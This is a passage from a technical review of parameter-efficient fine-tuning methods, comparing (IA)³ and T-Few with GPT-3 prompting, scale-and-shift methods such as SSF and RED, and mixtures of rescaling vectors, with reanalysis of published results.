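(IA)³ probably beat full fine-tuning partly because a few dozen examples can't determine three billion weights, so full fine-tuning partly fits accidents of the training set. The wider spread of full fine-tuning's results on COPA and HellaSwag is consistent with this. But having few parameters isn't enough, because prefix tuning has about as many as (IA)³ and scored more than five points lower. Prompt tuning has far fewer and did even worse. Liu and colleagues saw its validation accuracy fluctuate wildly during training, which suggests that it was hard to optimize. T0's earlier training probably also helped, by building computations that the model could reuse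 at different strengths for new tasks. The comparison doesn't test this, because every method in it started from T0.

### Most of the lead over GPT-3 came from inference

Liu and colleagues then applied the full recipe, T-Few, to the 11-billion-parameter T0. It scored 72.4 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with the training examples in its prompt. Smaller versions of GPT-3, with 13 and 6.7 billion parameters, scored 60.3 and 57.2 percent.

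Their main table also lists 66.9 percent for T0 with no examples at all. That would mean T0 was already level with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning. But the eleven T0 scores in their appendix average 62.5 percent. The average of the six scores outside natural language inference is exactly 66.9, so someone probably left out half of the table by mistake. Averages calculated from the appendix look like this:

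| Accuracy (%) | Natural language inference (5 scores) | Other tasks (6 scores) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, no examples | 57.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3 175B, examples in the prompt | 53.2 | 77.8 | 66.6 |
| T-Few | 65.4 | 78.2 | 72.4 |

With the correction, fine-tuning improved T0 by about ten points instead of five and a half. The biggest gain was on HellaSwag, from 33.7 to 67.1 percent. T-Few's lead over GPT-3 came mostly from natural language inference, where it was 12 points ahead. On ANLI, one of the inference benchmarks, GPT-3 scored between 34 and 40 percent, while guessing among the three answers gives 33 percent. On the other tasks, T-Few led by 0.4 points, and GPT-3 remained well ahead on HellaSwag, with 79.3 percent.

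Removing ingredients from T-Few shows how much of its accuracy came from (IA)³ itself:

| Version of T-Few (11 billion parameters) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 72.4 |
| Without pre-training the vectors | 70.8 |
| Without the two extra losses | 68.3 |
| Without either | 69.7 |

Even the plainest version was 7.2 points above T0 without examples and 3.1 above GPT-3, so most of the improvement came from training the vectors on the new task with an ordinary loss. The effect of pre-training the vectors depended on the extra losses. It raised accuracy by 1.6 points with them but lowered it by 1.4 without them. HellaSwag again had a large influence, since the extra losses added 15 points there, which accounts for more than a third of their average benefit.

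These comparisons don't show how much of (IA)³'s advantage over prompting came from fine-tuning itself. GPT-3 is a different model, without T0's training on prompted tasks, and its scores come from its developers' paper, which used examples they never published. Liu and colleagues tried giving T0 examples in its prompt, but its accuracy fell as they added more, probably because T0's training had used prompts without examples. They instead used T0's predecessor, the version of T5 adapted to continue text. Because of memory limits, they showed it one example at a time and averaged the predictions, and it scored 49.6 percent. The results do show that a specially prepared eleven-billion-parameter model with (IA)³ was a better choice in 2022 than GPT-3 with a prompt, at least for tasks like these.

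### RAFT

The RAFT benchmark was a stricter test. It has eleven classification tasks meant to resemble real work, each with 50 training examples and no validation set, and the test answers are not public. T-Few scored 75.8 percent and became the first system to exceed the human baseline of 73.5 percent. The next-best system scored 69.6 percent, and GPT-3 scored 62.7 percent.

T-Few beat the human baseline on seven of the eleven tasks. Its largest leads, more than 12 points each, were in finding papers about AI safety research and spotting potentially unfair terms of service. It was nearly 14 points behind at recognising hate speech in tweets. Liu and colleagues had to adapt the recipe for one task, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. They turned off the unlikelihood loss because it needed too much memory with so many wrong answers. They also listed all the categories in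 the input because some never appeared in the training examples.

### What a prediction cost

T-Few's cost advantage was much larger than its lead in accuracy. Liu and colleagues estimated the arithmetic operations for one prediction from the number of parameters and the number of tokens. T0 processes about 103 tokens, counting the input and all possible answers, and each token passes through either the encoder or the decoder, roughly half of the model:

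11 × 10⁹ × 103 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

GPT-3 also has to read 41 examples of 98 tokens each, and every token passes through the whole model:

2 × 175 × 10⁹ × (41 × 98 + 103) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵

The ratio is almost 1,300. The examples in the prompt account for a factor of 40, and the size and design of the model account for a factor of 32. Storing the keys and values of the examples for reuse would remove most of the first factor, but it takes about 144 gigabytes of memory for 32 examples of 512 tokens.

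Fine-tuning with T-Few took about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, about as many as GPT-3 needs for 20 predictions, or for nearly 800 if it reuses its stored keys and values. It ran for half an hour on one Nvidia A100 GPU and cost about two dollars. This excludes pre-training the vectors, which took about a day on four A100s but only has to be done once. In the official code repository, r-three's *T-Few*, the developers recommend a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory for the larger model and 40 for the smaller.

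### Later tests of T-Few

In the most thorough re-test, *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Aly, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained the three-billion-parameter T0 with T-Few on twelve datasets, using 32 examples per class. Its average score was 64.2, compared with 59.0 for SetFit, a method that fine-tunes a much smaller sentence encoder and needs no prompts.

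*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022), by SetFit's own developers, had reported a different result. SetFit matched the smaller version of T-Few with 8 examples per class and beat it by 5 points with 64, although the larger version of T-Few was 4.5 points ahead on RAFT. The choice of datasets explains much of the disagreement. On the seven datasets that Aly and colleagues shared with Liu and colleagues, mostly natural language inference, T-Few led SetFit by an average of 14 points. On the other five, which include spam detection and product reviews, SetFit led by 7, but the two methods are level without one dataset of Amazon reviews, on which T-Few did very badly.

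Aly and colleagues also found that T-Few depends heavily on the model it starts from. On ten of the datasets, T-Few averaged 64.5 with T0 but 49.8 with BART0, a 400-million-parameter model also trained on prompted tasks. SetFit averaged 59.9. BART0 is about eight times smaller than T0, which may be the main reason it did worse. Replacing the handwritten answer options with random words from the training data also cut T-Few's average from 64.2 to 57.7, much more than the difference between (IA)³ and full fine-tuning.

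Their experiments do support (IA)³ over LoRA. In an automated version of T-Few that generates its own prompts, (IA)³ alone averaged 65.2, LoRA alone 63.4 and the two together 66.3. (IA)³ also beat LoRA in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but the standard deviations here, 2.5 and 3.4 points, are again larger than the gap. By October 2023, T-Few had fallen to second place on RAFT, one point behind the leader.

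### Fine-tuning and prompting on the same model

Other researchers soon reported that prompting did better. In *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022), carefully choosing which examples to label and show to the model made prompting better than a strong fine-tuning method on three tasks, even with only 18 labelled examples. The prompted models included Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT, so model size may have affected this comparison too, this time in favour of prompting.

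Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared full fine-tuning and prompting on the same models, seven versions of OPT with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 examples, either in the prompt or as training data. The two methods did about equally well on test questions resembling the examples. On questions designed to catch models that rely on superficial word overlap, fine-tuning was 8 to 11 points better at 13 billion parameters, but the advantage disappeared at 30 billion.

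More recent work also found neither approach better overall. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, list Liu and colleagues' study among those that compared the two under unequal conditions. They tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters on artificial languages generated by a grammar, so no model could have seen the data before. The models had to give grammatical strings higher probabilities than slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning was better, with a few near-ties, when the test strings came from the same language as the training strings, and the two approaches were equal when the language changed.

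With very few examples, prompting can be the better choice. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), whose *IA2* method is unrelated to (IA)³, gave Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, four examples. Prompting scored 85.4 percent on the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 65.2 for fine-tuning with LoRA. On true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning, prompting scored 66.0 percent and fine-tuning 52.4. Fine-tuning was slightly ahead on two other datasets. On all five datasets where training and test questions came from the same source, the model's confidence matched its accuracy at least as well with prompting as with fine-tuning. The model's activations were also quite different under the two approaches, especially in the middle layers. When Mishra and colleagues first trained the model to reproduce the activations it had with examples in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on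 the answers, its accuracy on film reviews rose to 90.4 percent.

According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), developers increasingly replace standard fine-tuning with a mixture of fine-tuning and prompting with few examples, in which they fine-tune a model on inputs that contain labelled examples.

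## What does a learned shift add to a learned scale?

A scale-and-shift method multiplies each channel of an activation vector by one learned number and then adds another:

y = γ ⊙ x + β

Here γ is the rescaling vector, which usually starts at one, and β is the shift vector, which usually starts at zero. Neither depends on the input. Two well-known methods of this kind are SSF, for image classifiers, and RED, for language models. Their developers' experiments gave conflicting results on whether the scale or the shift matters more.

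Like a scale, a shift can merge into the linear layer before it. If that layer computes x = Wt + b, then

y = (γ ⊙ W)t + (γ ⊙ b + β)

For example, a channel with incoming weights (1, 2) and bias 1 turns the input (3, 1) into 6. A scale of 2 and a shift of −3 change that output to 9. Merging them into the layer gives weights (2, 4) and a bias of −1, which produce the same result. If the layer had no bias, merging the shift adds one. A scale alone can also produce a small shift when the layer already has a bias, because it multiplies the bias too.

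Lian and colleagues designed SSF to correct differences between the pretraining images and those of the new task. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in pretraining, but has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on the new images. A scale of 0.5 and a shift of −0.5 restore the original mean and standard deviation. Without the shift, a scale of 0.5 restores the standard deviation but leaves a mean of 2.5, while a scale of 0.4 restores the mean but leaves a standard deviation of 0.8.

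### Moving the kink

Rescaling can't make the network with hidden neurons relu(x) and relu(−x) compute relu(x − 1), because it leaves the network's kink at x = 0. With a shift before the nonlinearity, the first neuron computes relu(γ₁x + β₁), which has its kink at x = −β₁/γ₁. Setting γ₁ = 1, β₁ = −1 and the second neuron's scale to zero makes the network compute relu(x − 1) exactly.

A shift after the nonlinearity only adds a constant c:

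f(x) = l₁ · relu(x) + l₂ · relu(−x) + c

This moves the whole graph up or down and leaves the kink at x = 0. On inputs between 0 and 2, the best approximation to relu(x − 1) is still a straight line, now 0.5x − 0.25. Its squared error is 43 percent lower than that of the best fit without a constant.

In a deeper network, the constant reaches the next layer, where it acts like a shift before the nonlinearity. If the first layer passes on relu(x) − 1, a following ReLU neuron outputs relu(x − 1). The residual stream of a transformer can carry such constants through many layers. Ignoring normalization, adding β to the stream changes the input of a later neuron with incoming weights w by w · β, which raises or lowers its firing threshold. One shift vector moves the thresholds of all later neurons together, so training can't set each one separately.

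A shift changes a neuron's threshold but not the weighted sum it computes, so it can make the neuron fire on inputs where it used to output zero. Gating alone cannot do this. Good results from scale-and-shift tuning are therefore weaker evidence that a task needs only gating than equally good results from scales alone.

### Shifts inside attention

In attention, a shift has quite different effects on keys, queries and values. Adding β to every key changes a score to

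q · (k + β) = q · k + q · β

Adding a learned shift β to every key changes each attention score from q · k to q · k + q · β. For a given query, the extra term is the same for every token, and softmax ignores a constant added to all scores, so the shift has no effect. Adding β to the query instead gives q · k + β · k, which makes the head favor tokens with certain keys, whatever the original query was. By contrast, scaling the keys in this kind of attention has the same effect as scaling the queries by the same vector.

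A shift on the values passes straight through, because the attention weights add up to one:

Σᵢ aᵢ (vᵢ + β) = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ + β

The next matrix turns it into a constant in the residual stream, regardless of where the head attends.

With rotary position encoding, key shifts affect attention because the rotation makes the term they add to the attention score differ between tokens, so the head can favor certain distances. Vision transformers like the one in SSF's main tests have no rotary encoding, so their key shifts have no effect.

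### SSF on images

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Lian and colleagues put a scale and a shift after every operation with learned linear weights, including the normalization layers and both layers of the feed-forward network. Some shifts therefore come before a nonlinearity and can move the points where it bends. SSF adds about 0.2 million scales and shifts to the main test network's 86 million parameters, plus a new classification layer for each task.

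| Test | Training images | SSF (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB-1k, average of 19 tasks | 1,000 per task | 73.10 | 65.57 |
| Five sets of birds, flowers, dogs and cars | 1,020–21,536 per set | 90.72 | 88.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 93.99 | 93.82 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.28 million | 83.10 | 83.58 |

The abstract gives the gain on VTAB-1k as 11.48 percent, but this is a relative gain. The difference is 7.5 percentage points.

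VTAB-1k has three groups of tasks: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and structured tasks such as counting objects or estimating distances. *Efficient Adaptation of Large Vision Transformer via Adapter Re-Composing* (2023) lists the average for each group. SSF's published lead was 5.7 points on photographs, 3.2 on specialised images and 11.4 on structured tasks.

SSF lost its lead over full fine-tuning as the training sets grew, which Lian and colleagues attribute to full fine-tuning overfitting less with more data. SSF's slight lead on CIFAR-100 also depended on the architecture. It was 0.7 points behind full fine-tuning with the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and 1.7 points behind with AS-MLP-B, a network without attention.

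SSF did much worse on tasks other than classification. On object detection, it reached an average precision of 34.9, compared with 43.7 for full fine-tuning and 31.7 with the pretrained part of the network frozen. On labelling every pixel of an image, it scored 38.9, compared with 44.5 and 35.7. It closed only about a quarter of the gap between freezing and full fine-tuning on detection, and about a third on pixel labelling.

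SSF did better on unusual images. Lian and colleagues took the networks trained on ImageNet-1K and tested them on photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them (ImageNet-A), drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and images with added noise, blur and similar damage (ImageNet-C).

| What they trained | ImageNet-A, accuracy | ImageNet-R, accuracy | ImageNet-C, error (lower is better) |
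|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 34.49 | 51.29 | 46.47 |
| Last layer | 33.91 | 52.87 | 46.91 |
| Existing biases and last layer | 42.12 | 55.94 | 41.90 |
| SSF | 45.88 | 56.77 | 41.47 |

Lian and colleagues suggest that SSF is more robust because it leaves most of the pretrained parameters frozen. That can't be the whole explanation, since training only the last layer freezes even more parameters and was hardly more robust than full fine-tuning. Training only the biases, which learns shifts but no scales, produced most of SSF's advantage.

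### A smaller lead after retesting

Steitz and Roth (2024), in *Adapters Strike Back*, found that SSF's published code used the test set to determine when to stop training. Training for the full schedule lowered SSF's VTAB-1k accuracy by 1.1 points. They also fully fine-tuned the network with a learning rate they had found to work better, which changed the comparison with SSF far more.

In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned the learning rate, weight decay and other settings of 14 efficient methods the same way. Both studies weight the three groups of VTAB-1k tasks equally in their averages, so the table shows Lian and colleagues' results converted to the same measure.

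| Study | SSF (%) | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | 75.7 | – | 69.0 |
| Steitz and Roth | 74.6 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| Mai and colleagues | 76.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 |

SSF beats full fine-tuning by 6.0 points in one re-evaluation and by 0.4 in the other, mainly because their scores for full fine-tuning differ by 4.2 points. Their scores for SSF differ much less, and SSF is slightly below LoRA in both. SSF is probably a competitive way to adapt an image classifier with 1,000 examples, but its large published lead over full fine-tuning depended on a weak baseline.

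Data augmentation (random changes to the training images) also affected SSF's results. *Efficient Adaptation of Large Vision Transformer via Adapter Re-Composing* reports a rerun of SSF's code with only basic augmentation. The average over the 19 tasks fell from 73.1 to 70.6 percent, and accuracy on the small version of CIFAR-100 fell from 69 to 58 percent.

Robustness isn't specific to SSF either. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, on 100 photographs per ImageNet class. Eight efficient methods, not including SSF, averaged between 54.7 and 56.9 percent accuracy on four altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, while full fine-tuning averaged 42.5 percent. But when they interpolated between the fully fine-tuned weights and the original ones, full fine-tuning overtook the efficient methods on both ordinary and unusual images.

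### RED on language models

Representation Editing (RED) applies scales and shifts at far fewer places in the network than SSF. In *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put one scale vector and one shift vector on the output of each feed-forward network. RED therefore has one scale per channel of the residual stream, whereas (IA)³ has one per feed-forward neuron. A RED scale can't strengthen one neuron without affecting every other neuron that writes to the same channel.

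Wu and colleagues tested RED with RoBERTa, a model that reads text, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They also tested it with GPT-2, an older text generator from OpenAI, on the E2E challenge, in which a model turns structured data into text. BLEU measures how much the generated text overlaps with reference texts.

| Method | GLUE, RoBERTa base | GLUE, RoBERTa large | BLEU, GPT-2 medium | BLEU, GPT-2 large |
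|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.6 | 88.5 | 65.95 | 65.56 |
| LoRA | 84.7 | 88.1 | 67.43 | 68.24 |
| (IA)³ | 83.1 | 86.9 | 63.63 | 65.08 |
| RED | 84.3 | 87.9 | 64.86 | 65.77 |
| RED, also on queries, keys and values | 85.0 | 88.3 | 66.68 | 68.31 |

RED beat (IA)³ in all four comparisons with about a third as many parameters, but it trailed LoRA, which had about 16 times as many parameters as RED. Wu and colleagues then added scales and shifts to the queries, keys and values, and this extended version matched or beat LoRA in three of the four comparisons.

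RED's lead over (IA)³ on GLUE came from the smaller datasets. With RoBERTa base, RED was behind on the three datasets with more than 100,000 training examples and ahead on the other five. Its biggest lead was 4.5 points, or about six answers, on a test set of only 138 questions. Wu and colleagues also list training settings for the other main methods but not for (IA)³, so it's hard to tell whether they tuned it equally well.

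Wu and colleagues ran their largest test on LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion parameters. RED trains 2 × 4,096 numbers in each of the model's 32 blocks, or 262,144 in total. They trained on the highest-rated answer to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, rated by GPT-4.

| Method | Parameters trained | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Open LLM Leaderboard (%) |
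|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6,739 million | 80.93 | 4.35 | 56.19 |
| LoRA | 8.39 million | 81.48 | 4.43 | 55.13 |
| RED | 0.26 million | 81.69 | 4.40 | 54.09 |

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. RED's lead of 0.21 points over LoRA corresponds to about two prompts, so RED, LoRA and full fine-tuning are practically level. MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations, also shows little difference. RED came last on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests knowledge and reasoning. On the leaderboard's school mathematics problems, RED scored 11.9 percent, LoRA 15.0 and full fine-tuning 16.2.

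RED also trained for ten passes through the data, compared with three for the other two methods, so it saved far more on storage than on training.

### Why the ablations disagree

Both teams trained again with either the scale or the shift removed. Lian and colleagues used CIFAR-100, and Wu and colleagues used three GLUE datasets, apparently with RoBERTa large, since the full method's scores nearly match those for that model. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same. The last row shows (IA)³ with RoBERTa large, from Wu and colleagues' main comparison.

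| Trained vectors | SSF, CIFAR-100 | RED, MRPC | RED, CoLA | RED, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and shift | 93.99 | 90.3 | 68.1 | 88.7 |
| Shift only | 93.49 | 89.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |
| Scale only | 93.74 | 75.8 | 46.9 | 87.2 |
| (IA)³, scale only | – | 87.1 | 63.2 | 89.3 |

Removing the scale from SSF lowered accuracy by 0.50 points, and removing the shift lowered it by 0.25. The difference is about 25 of the 10,000 test images, and Lian and colleagues give no error bars, so it is weak evidence of which vector matters more. Training only the last layer reached 88.70 percent. Either vector alone achieved more than 90 percent of SSF's gain over that baseline, which suggests that the two largely substitute for each other.

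In RED, dropping the scale lowered the average score by 1.3 points, and dropping the shift lowered it by 12.4. Almost all of the 12.4-point drop came from MRPC and CoLA, so it is weaker evidence for shifts than it first appears. On QQP, dropping the shift lowered the score by 1.5 points and dropping the scale lowered it by 1.1.

Scales alone can do much better than they do in RED. On the same model, (IA)³ averages 79.9 over the three datasets without any shifts, while RED averages 70.0 without shifts and 82.4 with them. About ten of the 12.4 points that RED loses without shifts therefore can't be due to a general weakness of scales. (IA)³ has six times as many scales as RED, and they act on keys, values and individual neurons. SSF's scales also act at many positions inside each block. Placement is thus a likely reason why scales did so badly in RED and so well in SSF.

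Training may also explain why scales alone did badly on some tasks. RED's optimizer, AdamW, takes steps of roughly similar size for scales and shifts. If a channel's value is 0.1, raising its scale by 0.1 changes the output by only 0.01, while raising its shift by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1. With small activations, scales may therefore need a higher learning rate or more steps. Wu and colleagues' settings imply that RED trained for about 2,300 steps on MRPC, 5,300 on CoLA and 114,000 on QQP, and scales alone did badly only on the two short runs. A scale-only run with its own learning rate would test this explanation, but Wu and colleagues don't mention one.

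Existing biases probably don't explain the disagreement, since both RoBERTa and the vision transformer have biases that a scale can multiply. A shift might matter more in models without biases, such as LLaMA-2, but neither ablation included such a model.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the task from that of the method, because one ablation used images and the other text. Mai and colleagues tested more image tasks. Training only the existing biases, which amounts to learning shifts, averaged 75.6 percent on VTAB-1k, compared with 76.0 for SSF. In Lian and colleagues' original comparison, biases alone were 11 points behind. With its extra vectors, SSF led by about two points on structured tasks but was about one point behind on specialised images.

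Steitz and Roth found a similarly small benefit when they added a learned per-channel scale to adapters that already had biases. Accuracy on their validation images rose from 76.0 to 76.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. So on image tasks, a learned scale adds little to a method that already learns shifts.

### Choosing with scales, training with shifts

*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) uses scales to select attention heads and shifts to fine-tune them. It first trains a scale vector on the output of every head, with a penalty that keeps most entries close to one. It then ranks the heads by how far their scales moved and keeps the top 3 or 10 percent. Finally, it discards the scales and trains only a shift vector for each selected head.

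Yin and colleagues also tried choosing the heads by training shifts instead of scales. They compared the two methods on three language models, each with three tasks: answering questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), reasoning from an altered fact, and working out family relationships. After the final training of the shifts, accuracy averaged 73.4 percent with heads chosen by scales, 69.9 with heads chosen by shifts and 69.4 with random heads. They suggest that scales are less prone to overfitting when choosing heads because they can only amplify or suppress what is already in the activations. But more than half of the 3.5-point advantage over shifts came from one model on TruthfulQA, so the benefit may not be general.

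On the three tasks, LoFiT with 10 percent of the heads averaged 74.1 to 75.9 percent, depending on the model, compared with 74.5 to 75.2 for RED and 72.6 to 77.1 for LoRA. LoFiT's final shifts contain 12,000 to 20,000 numbers, roughly 20 times fewer than RED's vectors. Including the first-stage scales, LoFiT trains about half as many parameters as RED. On four datasets of commonsense questions and mathematics, LoFiT was 1.7 points behind RED with Llama 2 7B and 0.4 points ahead with Llama 2 13B.

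A shift on a head's output becomes a fixed vector in the residual stream, just as a shift on the values does. The finished LoFiT model therefore differs from the original only by one constant vector in each block that contains a selected head. It still kept up with RED, which suggests that RED's scales contributed little on these tasks. The training sets all had 500 examples or fewer, so the result may not hold with more data.

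### When shifts grow too large

Adding the same vector at every position can also make a model less accurate. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained newer language models on 5,000 mathematics examples with RED and other methods, and RED made most of the models worse. Llama 3 8B fell from 80.0 to 73.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Qwen3-8B fell from 82.0 to 54.2 percent on the harder MATH500. LoRA left Qwen3-8B's MATH500 score almost unchanged at 81.8 percent.

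Liang and colleagues report that training hardly changed the scales, so they looked for the cause of the decline in the shifts. Earlier research had found that language models represent the size of a number along a direction in activation space. If n is that direction, a shift β changes the number that a linear readout recovers by n · β, regardless of the original number. In the experiments, pushing activations along this direction caused errors in four-digit addition, and many of RED's shifts exceeded the strength at which these errors began. But mistakes with numbers made up only 18 percent of the errors that Liang and colleagues counted, so this effect can explain only part of the decline.

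BREP keeps both the scale and shift vectors but controls the size of the shifts. It also trains on only the beginning of each solution and applies the vectors only to the first tokens of an answer. With BREP, Llama 3 8B reached 82.8 percent on GSM8K, and Qwen3-8B reached 82.6 percent on MATH500. Without the size control, Llama 3 8B scored 80.0 percent on GSM8K, the same as before fine-tuning. With the size control but with the vectors applied throughout the answer, it scored 80.4 percent, so limiting where the vectors act helped about as much as limiting the size of the shifts.

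## Can rescaling turn a base model into one that follows instructions?

Instruction tuning takes a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trains it to follow instructions. T-Few's results don't show whether rescaling can do this, because T-Few added (IA)³ vectors to T0, which had already been instruction-tuned. RED matched LoRA on chat-style questions starting from a base model, but it learned shifts as well as scales.

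*Pushing Mixture of Experts to the Limit* (Zadouri, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) tests this more directly. It trains T5 models on P3, the collection of prompted datasets used to train T0, then evaluates them without examples in the prompt on eight datasets absent from the training data. These are the datasets used to test T-Few, minus Story Cloze. The table shows the three-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across the eight datasets, using the median over prompt wordings for each.

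| What they trained | Share of parameters (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One set of (IA)³ vectors | 0.018 | 52.90 |
| LoRA, width four | 0.3 | 57.51 |
| Mixture of ten vector sets | 0.32 | 59.93 |
| Mixture of thirty vector sets | 0.68 | 60.61 |
| Everything | 100 | 60.06 |

Random guessing would average about 43 percent. With one fixed set of vectors, the model scored well above that but seven points below full fine-tuning. With ten sets, blended differently for each token, it nearly matched full fine-tuning.

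### Blending vectors token by token

Wherever (IA)³ has one rescaling vector, the mixture has several, l₁ to lₙ, which Zadouri and colleagues call experts. A small trained matrix, the router, determines how much each one counts:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by its matrix to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights s₁(x) to sₙ(x) that add up to one.
2. The model averages the experts with these weights: l(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) lᵢ.
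3. It multiplies the activation by l(x), just as (IA)³ multiplies it by a fixed vector.

This is called soft merging. Applying every expert separately and averaging the results would give the same answer, but would take more multiplications.

Suppose there are two experts, l₁ = (2, 0.5) and l₂ = (0, 1.5), and the router gives a token the scores 1.1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the blended vector is

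0.75 × (2, 0.5) + 0.25 × (0, 1.5) = (1.5, 0.75)

If another token gets the scores 0 and 1.1, its vector is (0.5, 1.25). If both tokens have activations of (4, 4), rescaling changes the first token's to (6, 3) and the second's to (2, 5).

The blended vector can't be merged into the weights. The first row of the weight matrix would have to be multiplied by 1.5 for the first token and by 0.5 for the second, so no single matrix works for both. The model has to keep its routers and compute the blend at every token.

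The mixture can therefore turn a channel up on some inputs and down on others, which a fixed vector can't do. It still can't make a silent ReLU neuron fire, and each channel's scale must lie between the smallest and largest values the experts have for it. With only two experts, a single number per token, s₁, sets the scales of all the channels. This may partly explain why two vector sets reached only 53.34 percent, while five reached 59.01.

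### Model size and routing

The mixture helped at every size, but it came closest to full fine-tuning at three billion parameters:

| Model size | One set (%) | Ten sets (%) | Sixty sets (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 50.39 | 52.47 | 53.63 | 56.01 |
| 3 billion | 52.90 | 59.93 | 59.83 | 60.06 |
| 11 billion | 59.12 | 62.30 | 64.08 | 65.03 |

Ten sets closed 37 percent of the gap in the smallest model and 54 percent in the largest. Sixty sets closed 58 and 84 percent, respectively.

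Blending the experts worked better than selecting one or two for each token. The three-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 59.93 percent with blending, 57.45 percent when each token used only the two experts with the highest weights, and 54.92 percent when it used only the top one. Adding a loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, as is common in mixture-of-experts models, lowered the top-two version's accuracy by another 1.5 points.

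Zadouri and colleagues also tried computing the weights from an embedding of the whole prompt, so that the blend differed between prompts but not between tokens. On seven datasets, with ANLI left out, the three-billion-parameter model averaged 55.6 percent with one fixed set of scales, 57.8 with prompt-level weights and 62.9 with token-level weights. For the eleven-billion-parameter model the figures were 61.5, 64.1 and 64.7. Most of the smaller model's gain therefore depended on varying the scales within a prompt, while the larger model got most of its gain from varying them only between prompts.

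The experts specialized to some degree. In the last feed-forward layer of a 770-million-parameter model with five experts, expert 3 got the most weight on both QuAIL, a reading-comprehension dataset used in training, and CB, a held-out dataset. Expert 2 got the most weight on CommonGen, a training task that involves writing sentences from given words, and on the held-out Winogrande. But these results come from one layer of the smallest model, where five experts raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so they do little to explain why the larger mixtures did well.

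### Was one vector set given a fair chance?

Nearly half of the seven-point gain at three billion parameters came from CB, where accuracy rose from 50 to 75 percent. CB has only 56 test questions, so this is a difference of 14 answers. With ten sets, performance on WiC fell by three points and HellaSwag barely changed, although Zadouri and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across the unseen tasks. Averaging over prompt wordings instead of taking the median reduces the gain to 5.4 points, which still closes most of the gap to full fine-tuning but leaves the mixture 0.8 points behind.

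The mixture also has more parameters than a single set. Its ten vector sets make up 0.18 percent of the model, and the other 0.14 percent it adds is presumably the routers. The published count for thirty sets, 0.68 percent, seems to leave out the growth of the routers, and the true share is probably closer to 1 percent. Parameter count can't fully explain the mixture's advantage, because LoRA trained about as many parameters as the ten-set mixture and scored 2.4 points lower. In runs with very large batches, the routers tended to collapse onto one expert and accuracy fell to roughly the level of a single vector set, which also suggests that the blending itself mattered.

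The learning rate is a bigger worry. The single vector set was trained at 0.0003, a tenth of the rate Liu and colleagues used for T-Few. Zadouri and colleagues had tried rates up to 0.003 and preferred 0.0003 because their mixtures then did better relative to single adapters and full fine-tuning. That doesn't show which rate is best for a single set. But the run lasted 500,000 steps, which gave the vectors plenty of time to change, so the low rate may have hurt performance less than it seems.

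Such settings can make a large difference in full fine-tuning. The original T0 of this size scored 51.91 percent on the same datasets, one point below the single vector set. Zadouri and colleagues retrained it with a larger batch and a higher learning rate and got 60.06 percent. That eight-point gain is larger than the gap between the single vector set and their fully fine-tuned model. Their model was also trained on only 2.6 million examples, compared with 16 million for the vectors, so it might have improved further too.

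Input-dependent scales probably do help, but a well-tuned fixed set might not have been seven points worse. All of these models were T5 encoder-decoder models, and the tests didn't measure how well a model writes because they had fixed answer options.

### Scales computed from the prompt

*PARA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on LLaMA-2 7B, a decoder-only model. Each block has a small network that takes the vector of the prompt's last token, compresses it to 12 numbers and expands these into scales for the queries, the values and the feed-forward activations. The scales start at one. The model computes them once per prompt and reuses them for every token of the answer, so it generated 32.8 tokens per second, almost as many as with (IA)³ (33.1) and more than with unmerged LoRA (25.1).

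When the methods were trained separately on five tasks, including school mathematics and database queries, PARA averaged 81.5 percent, (IA)³ 80.0, LoRA 80.4 and full fine-tuning 82.2. PARA therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between (IA)³ and full fine-tuning, although that gap was only about two points. Liu, Zhao and colleagues list 9.8 million parameters for (IA)³, sixteen times as many as the ordinary version would have on this model, and do not explain the difference.

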